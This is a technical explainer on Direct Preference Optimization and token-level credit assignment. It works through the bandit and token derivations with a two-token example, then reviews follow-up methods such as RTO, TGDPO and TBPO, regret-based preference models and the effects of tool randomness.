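Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in 2023, deriving it for the response bandit. DPO minimizes a loss on a fixed set of comparisons between responses, without importance ratios or a separate reward model. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues derived the same loss in the token MDP, where it implies a score for every token even though raters judged only whole responses.

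### The bandit derivation

DPO starts from the RLHF objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, set out the derivation, which for a single prompt goes as follows:

1. Define a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by an exponential of its reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

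The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

2. With this definition, the objective for any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is smallest, at 0, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

3. Solve the definition for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

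4. Insert this into the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends only on the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training gives the DPO loss for a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\Big)$$

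The cancellation is what makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

In the two-token example, the reference policy is uniform and only "aa" earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of "aa" by $e$, about 2.718, and leaves the other weights unchanged. After normalization, "aa" has a probability of 0.475 and each of the other three responses has 0.175. The value of $\log Z$ is 0.357.

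### The token derivation

In the token MDP, the optimal policy must weigh each token's consequences for the rest of the response. This requires a soft value, the highest expected reward minus KL penalty that any policy can achieve from a prefix. Once a response is complete, its soft value is 0. Before that,

$$V^*(s_t) = \beta \log \sum_{a} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{Q^*(s_t, a)/\beta}, \qquad Q^*(s_t, a) = r(s_t, a) + V^*(s_{t+1})$$

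where $s_{t+1}$ is the prefix with $a$ appended. $Q^*$ is the value of choosing a particular token and continuing optimally. After "a" in the example, the soft value is $\log(0.5e + 0.5)$, or 0.620. This lies between the reference policy's average reward of 0.5 and the maximum of 1. A weaker penalty moves it towards the maximum, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.931.

The optimal policy has the same exponential form as in the bandit, but for one token at a time: $\pi^*(a \mid s_t) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)\, e^{(Q^*(s_t,a) - V^*(s_t))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and substituting for $Q^*$ gives

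$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

This is a rearranged Bellman equation, the standard relation between the value of a state and the value of the state that follows it. Adding it up over a response makes all the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = R(x,y) - V^*(s_1)$$

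Two responses to the same prompt share the start value $V^*(s_1)$, which equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ and cancels from the Bradley-Terry formula in the same way. The token log-ratios add up to the log-ratio of the response, so the loss and the training code are the same under both formulations.

The table shows the calculation for each token in the example.

| Token | Soft value before it | Reward plus soft value after it | Log-ratio |
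|---|---|---|---|
| "a" at the start | 0.357 | 0.620 | 0.263 |
| "b" at the start | 0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| "a" after "a" | 0.620 | 1 | 0.380 |
| "b" after "a" | 0.620 | 0 | −0.620 |
| Either token after "b" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios of "aa" add up to 0.643, which equals the reward of 1 minus the start value of 0.357. The reward came only at the end, but the log-ratios spread it over both tokens. The log-ratios of "ab" are 0.263 for its good first token and −0.620 for its bad second token, similar to the advantages of 0.25 and −0.5 computed from the uniform policy's exact values.

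### Potential-based shaping

Suppose a designer gives a robot one point for every step towards the exit of a maze and deducts one point for every step away from it. The robot gets useful feedback earlier but can't gain points by walking in circles. This is an example of potential-based shaping, which replaces a reward $r$ with $r + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, where the potential $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

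With $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped reward is the token's log-ratio times $\beta$, which equals the advantage $Q^*(s_t, y_t) - V^*(s_t)$. Because the soft value already subtracts the KL penalty, this advantage averages slightly above 0 under the optimal policy. At the first token of the example, the average is 0.046, which equals the KL penalty at that token.

Shaping of this kind also preserves preferences. The total is 0.643 for "aa" and −0.357 for every other response. The difference is still 1, so raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula still prefer "aa" 73% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues prove that log-ratios can represent every reward function, up to changes that affect neither preferences nor the optimal policy. In principle, DPO can therefore recover the advantages, which are enough to choose the best token, but not the rewards a rater had in mind for individual tokens.

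"From r to Q*" also describes a language model as "always" the optimal Q-function for some reward. This is true even of a network with random parameters, because we can take any model's log-ratios as the reward and call the model optimal for it. The claim becomes useful only when training on preferences makes that reward resemble what people want.

### Where the assumptions enter

The start value cancels only if both responses have the same prompt. Suppose a program treats "a" and "b" as two different prompts and compares the continuation "b" after each. Both continuations receive zero reward, so raters should be indifferent. But the optimal policy's log-ratios are −0.620 and 0, so the DPO formula predicts that 35% of raters will prefer the first.

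The sum also relies on the final value being 0, which is true only of finished responses. If raters compare "a" with "b" before the second token, neither has earned a reward, but their log-ratios differ by 0.620, so the formula predicts that 65% of raters prefer "a". This might be right if the raters think ahead, but not if they judge only the reward so far. Cutting off responses at a maximum length can cause the same problem.

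In the token-level derivation, the intermediate values cancel because each token leads to exactly one next prefix. The bandit derivation makes the same assumption implicitly, since it treats the complete text as the policy's choice. The assumption may not hold in a conversation or a tool call, where a user or tool writes part of the text.

### Evidence from a summarization model

Rafailov and colleagues looked for token-level credit in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model that they trained with DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant was offered $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers took a correct summary, changed the offer to $250,000 and the job to a management position, and colored each token by its log-ratio. Both errors stood out, while most other tokens kept similar log-ratios. In two other examples, the errors "busted knee" and "iPhone" also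 stood out.

A low log-ratio means that preference training made a token less likely than it was under the reference policy. A token that is merely surprising need not have a low log-ratio, because the reference policy's probability is in the denominator. The model also identified the second error in a summary that already contained the first, so it was not simply giving low scores to everything after a mistake. Still, these are a few hand-picked examples, and Rafailov and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and call for a larger study.

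Their other test used beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step instead of sampling just one. Under the token derivation, searching for a text with high reward and high reference probability is equivalent to searching for one with high probability under the optimal policy. If DPO has found that policy, beam search should therefore produce better summaries. With five beams, the model's win rate against the human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10–15% on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell.

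Rafailov and colleagues interpret the decline as over-optimization of an imperfect learned reward, which fits their theory. But beam search can also improve models without preference training, and this test included only DPO-trained models, so the gain doesn't show that the token scores are accurate.

### Why likelihoods fall

DPO often makes both chosen and rejected responses less likely, with the rejected ones falling further. This can happen because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios.

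Rafailov and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, the log-ratio is the negative of a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The average log-ratio of the trained policy to the reference policy, measured on text sampled from the reference policy, starts at 0 and becomes negative as soon as the trained policy changes. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the chosen responses before running DPO. If the reference policy then generates text similar to the chosen responses, their average log-ratio must fall too. In tests without this fine-tuning, the average for chosen responses had little trend and stayed above 0.

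The effect can appear even without fine-tuning on chosen responses. Suppose we draw pairs from the uniform policy in the two-token example, and raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The chosen response is "aa" 34% of the time. Under the optimal policy, the average log-ratio is −0.021 for chosen responses and −0.194 for rejected ones. The policy has learned the preference perfectly, yet chosen responses have become slightly less likely on average because many comparisons were between two bad responses.

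The identity holds for whole responses as well as for single tokens, so falling likelihoods are not evidence for the token-level formulation. The identity also does not show that the fall is harmless. In the example, the lost probability goes to "aa", but in a real model it could go to text that no rater has seen. Rafailov and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of overfitting.

### Whether the loss determines token scores

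The loss depends on a response only through the sum of its log-ratios. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) object in *TokenRatio* that this leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit, so early mistakes can spread through a long text even as the loss falls.

Suppose raters compare only "aa" with "bb" and prefer "aa" 73% of the time. The loss is then lowest for any policy that makes "aa" 2.718 times as likely as "bb", as all three policies in the table do.

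| Policy | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.475 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Changes only the first token | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Changes only the second token | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.366 | 0.134 |

Preference labels on whole responses don't identify which tokens account for the preference. The gradient doesn't identify them either, since it gives every token in the chosen response the same positive weight and every token in the rejected response the same negative weight.

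With enough comparisons, sums over whole responses can determine the score of each token. When raters compare "aa" with "ab", the shared first token cancels from the loss, so the comparison trains only the second token's probability. Comparisons with "ba" then show how much the first token matters. Once the data cover all four responses, only the optimal policy fits them, and the chain rule gives its token probabilities.

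Real datasets never cover all possible responses, and two long answers usually diverge within a few words. The network therefore has to learn that an invented salary is bad from many rejected summaries in which invented facts appear next to different words. A large network could reasonably learn this, and the colored examples suggest that Pythia learned some of it, but the theorem does not guarantee this generalization from related cases. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the training data determine how close the learned advantage is to the true one.

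### Using DPO's token scores as rewards

If DPO's token scores are informative, they should help another algorithm learn. Zhong and colleagues tested this with Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO). They train a model with DPO, then run PPO on a fresh copy of the starting model. Each token's reward is 0.05 times its log-ratio under the DPO model, minus the usual KL penalty. The last token's reward also includes a score from a small reward model, which helps prevent extremely long or short responses.

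They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to users' requests. The win rates below are corrected for the judge's bias towards long or elaborately formatted answers.

| Training method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 13.2% |
| PPO with one reward at the end | 19.5% | 16.2% |
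| RTO, all rewards moved to the end | 21.1% | 13.1% |
| RTO, rewards moved to the end of each sentence | 23.8% | 19.0% |
| RTO | 27.0% | 20.3% |
| RTO, with DPO's total subtracted at the end | 27.5% | 19.2% |

The three versions that only move rewards give each response the same total, so the difference between them must come from when the rewards arrive. In the last row, the total equals the small reward model's score, and DPO's scores don't affect it. This version still does about as well as RTO, which suggests that DPO's scores help mainly by providing feedback earlier.

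Subtracting the total of DPO's token scores at the end doesn't change which policy is best, even if the scores are wrong. Each prefix in the token MDP records its complete history, so the sum of the scores so far is a function of the state and can serve as a potential. Any way of splitting a reward over tokens is therefore valid shaping if the program corrects the total at the end, though a bad split can slow learning.

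Part of the benefit may arise because PPO only weakly credits early tokens for a final reward at $\lambda = 0.95$, the setting that Zhong and colleagues used. Splitting the same total reward evenly or randomly across tokens might also have helped, but none of these variants tests that. The results are good evidence that early rewards help PPO, but weaker evidence that DPO assigns them to the right tokens.

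*Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* argues that scores from generation probabilities can assign credit inaccurately, because one network must both generate text and evaluate it. It proposes a separate token-level reward model, also trained on preferences without token labels. On mathematical reasoning tasks, using this model with PPO raised the share of problems solved by 5.85 percentage points over an outcome-only reward and by 4.56 points over another token-level reward model. With REINFORCE, the gains were 4.70 and 5.73 points. These results support learning token scores from comparisons of whole responses, but not necessarily deriving them from DPO.

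### What RTO's theorems cover

Zhong and colleagues also give two theoretical arguments for token rewards, one of which concerns a search for the best response of $H$ tokens from a vocabulary of $A$. Each token's reward is the logarithm of its probability under a strong model. A learner given only the total reward for each response may have to try all $A^H$ responses. If it is given every token's reward, and the strong model assigns the best response a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, then $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ attempts are enough.

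With two tokens, 20 steps and a best response of probability 1/8, this is 16 attempts instead of about a million. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so adding tokens to a prefix can't raise its total. Once the total falls too low, the learner can discard every response that starts with that prefix. The result shows how valuable exact token rewards would be, but not that a method can obtain them from human comparisons.

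The other argument does start from comparisons of whole responses. It assumes that a token's reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, $\phi(s,a)^\top \theta$, and that only the weights $\theta$ are unknown. The learner estimates the weights by maximum likelihood, lowers the reward of anything the data cover poorly, and then computes the exact optimal policy $\hat\pi$ for this pessimistic reward. With high probability, its shortfall from the best achievable objective is at most

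$$2\varrho\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim d^*}\big[\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \hat\pi(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

Here $d^*$ describes the prefixes and tokens that the optimal policy visits, and $\Sigma$ summarizes how the features differ between the compared responses. The norm is large for features that the comparisons provide little information about. If the data cover the optimal policy's choices, the first term typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. So comparisons of whole responses can be enough to learn token rewards if the same features recur in different texts.

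The factor $\varrho$ grows with $\sqrt{d}$ and contains a term that grows exponentially with the largest total reward the model class allows. That term is about 3 when the largest total is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. When one response is much better than another, nearly every rater prefers it, so the comparison gives little information about the size of the difference. The theorem covers only the pessimistic method with known features, not the combination of DPO and PPO that produced the benchmark results.

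### Building tokens into the loss

*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes DPO's loss instead of running PPO. It multiplies each token's log-ratio by a weight before summing over the tokens. If $\hat r_t$ is an earlier DPO model's score for a token, the weight is $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in a chosen response and $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in a rejected one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a token in a chosen response gets a weight of 1.2 if its score is 0.4, and 0.9 if its score is −0.2.

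A weight of 0.9 on a bad token in a chosen response is still positive, so the loss directly raises that token's probability, though by less than it raises the probability of other tokens. Zhu and colleagues say instead that the loss lowers the probability of such tokens.

The derivation treats every prefix as a separate problem and assumes that the prefixes come from a fixed distribution, although they depend on the policy. With unequal weights, the partition functions of the prefixes no longer cancel. Zhu and colleagues drop these terms, arguing that they don't depend on the trained policy and that adding a constant inside an increasing function doesn't change which policy scores higher.

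Dropping the constants is valid for one comparison but not for a sum over many. Suppose two comparisons push the same score $\varphi$ in opposite directions, with a total loss of $-\log\sigma(\varphi + c) - \log\sigma(-\varphi)$. This loss is minimized at $\varphi = -0.5$ when $c = 1$, but at $\varphi = 0$ when $c$ is dropped. Dropping the constants can therefore change the policy that training finds, so the weighted loss is better judged by its results than by this derivation.

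Across four combinations of model and preference data, TGDPO beat DPO by 1.7 to 6.2 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 2.2 to 4.3 on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, which also uses a language model as judge, TGDPO's win rate was higher in three cases and slightly lower in one. When Zhu and colleagues trained longer, until the loss stopped falling, DPO's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 dropped from 41.7% to 30.7%, while TGDPO's reached 43.9%.

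The source of the token scores made little difference, though. TGDPO models reached win rates of 42.8% and 43.9% when guided by DPO models with win rates of 34.8% and 41.7%, respectively. Zhu and colleagues present this as robustness. It could also mean that the two DPO models rank tokens similarly, or that the weights help for reasons unrelated to accurate credit assignment. Shuffling the weights within each response would help tell these explanations apart.

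Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger assumption. Their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), applies the Bradley-Terry formula at every position, comparing the $t$-th token of the chosen response with the $t$-th token of the rejected one. The two tokens usually follow different prefixes, so the values of the prefixes don't cancel and the loss needs a correction. For the second tokens of "aa" and "bb", for example, the correction multiplies the expected probability ratio by 0.538 because the prefix "a" is better than "b". One version of TBPO trains a small additional network to estimate the correction, and the other computes it from KL divergences.

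The probability that one response beats another is then the product of the probabilities at each position. If two two-token responses are equally good at both positions, each wins with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the two probabilities add up to 0.5 rather than 1. The model describes a rater who prefers a response only if it wins at every position, which excludes anyone who prefers an answer despite its clumsy opening sentence.

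Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds and the network is flexible enough, minimizing their loss yields the policy that makes the best choice at every prefix, where "best" means the best next token if the reference policy writes everything after it. In the two-token example, a first "a" has a value of 0.5 under the uniform policy, so the resulting policy starts with "a" with probability 0.622. DPO's optimal policy does so with probability 0.650, because its first-token probability reflects its own better choice of second token. The difference in the full objective is tiny here, 0.356 against 0.357, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it stays small over hundreds of tokens.

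On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the better TBPO version averaged 60.95 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, against 59.30 for DPO and 59.66 for the best competitor. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the averages were 70.50 for TBPO, 66.24 for DPO and 67.91 for the best competitor. TBPO also won more comparisons on 200 dialogue prompts while writing shorter answers. Its loss ignores the part of the longer response in each pair that extends past the end of the shorter one, which may have affected length. Like the gains of TGDPO, these results show that token-level changes to DPO can be useful, but they don't test whether people's preferences have the assumed structure.

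### Preferences as judgments of decisions

All of these methods assume that raters compare rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposes that people often compare the quality of decisions instead. In one of its examples, a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. One robot takes two steps towards the goal and another takes two steps away. Both lose two points, so a model based on rewards predicts indifference, although most people would prefer the first robot's behavior.

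Their alternative is regret, the amount by which a sequence of actions falls short of optimal behavior. It is the negative sum of the optimal advantages:

$$\mathrm{regret} = -\sum_{t} A^*(s_t, a_t), \qquad A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The values in this definition include no KL penalty. The robot that heads for the goal has a regret of 0, and the other has a regret of 4, two for the wasted steps and two for the steps needed to undo them. The probability of preferring one sequence follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with negative regret in place of reward. When people compared short routes in a simulated delivery task, the regret-based model predicted their choices better than the reward-based one, and training with it led to better policies.

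The two models are identical for complete responses to the same prompt with no outside input, because the regret of each response is the start value minus its reward, and the start value cancels when two responses are compared. Ordinary preference data therefore can't show which model describes the raters. The models differ for unfinished texts. In the two-token example, neither "a" nor "b" has produced any reward after one token, but no reward is possible after "b", so the regret model predicts that 73% of raters prefer "a".

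If raters judge by regret, a network trained to predict their choices learns advantages, even if developers call its output a reward. Knox and colleagues found that treating these advantages as rewards does little harm. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, so choosing the highest-scoring action at each step is optimal whatever the discount factor. Knox and colleagues had also objected to treating each reply in a conversation as a separate problem, but that objection no longer applies if the score is already an advantage, because it then includes the reply's effect on later turns.

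However, a learned advantage is only approximate, and a small constant error can matter when scores are summed. In grid-world experiments, such errors could make an agent avoid finishing its task or finish too early. Similarly, in text generation, a small bonus on every token would reward long answers, and a small penalty would reward short ones. This may be why RTO needs a score for the whole response to keep lengths reasonable.

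### When a tool or user adds randomness

With random transitions, the state that follows an action may be better or worse than expected. Zhong and colleagues show that the sum of log-ratios then contains an additional term:

$$\sum_{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t) - V^*(s_1) + \sum_{t} \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big] - V^*(s_{t+1})\Big)$$

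The last sum measures luck. It is 0 when appending a token has only one possible result, but not when a search engine or a user responds. It also differs between two transcripts with the same prompt, so it doesn't cancel.

Suppose a model can answer a question from memory, for a reward of 1, or run a search. A quarter of searches find an excellent source, for a reward of 5, and the rest find nothing, for a reward of 0. The model makes no further choices after the search. Searching has an expected reward of 1.25, so it is the better decision. With $\beta = 1$, the log-ratio for searching should be 0.25 higher than for answering from memory.

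Raters who judge the results prefer a successful search to the answer from memory 98% of the time and an unsuccessful one 27% of the time, for an average of 45% across all comparisons. The search engine's text has the same probability under both policies, so it cancels out of the log-ratio, and DPO has to give successful and unsuccessful searches the same score. DPO fits the 45% average with a log-ratio that is 0.21 lower for searching than for answering from memory, so it learns the worse decision.

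The bandit derivation has the same problem, because treating the whole transcript as one action would let the optimal policy make successful search results more likely, which the model cannot do. A separate reward model has an advantage because its input can include the search results. It could learn scores of 5, 0 and 1 from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning would then average over successful and unsuccessful searches and favor searching.

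DPO's loss would be correct if raters judged the decision instead of the result. Each log-ratio is an advantage even when transitions are random, so if preferences depend on the sum of advantages, no other terms have to cancel. Such raters would prefer the search about 56% of the time, whatever it found, and DPO would learn the correct difference of 0.25. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or the design of the rating interface can influence which they do. Developers who use DPO for agents may therefore need to tell raters whether to penalize a sensible search that found nothing.
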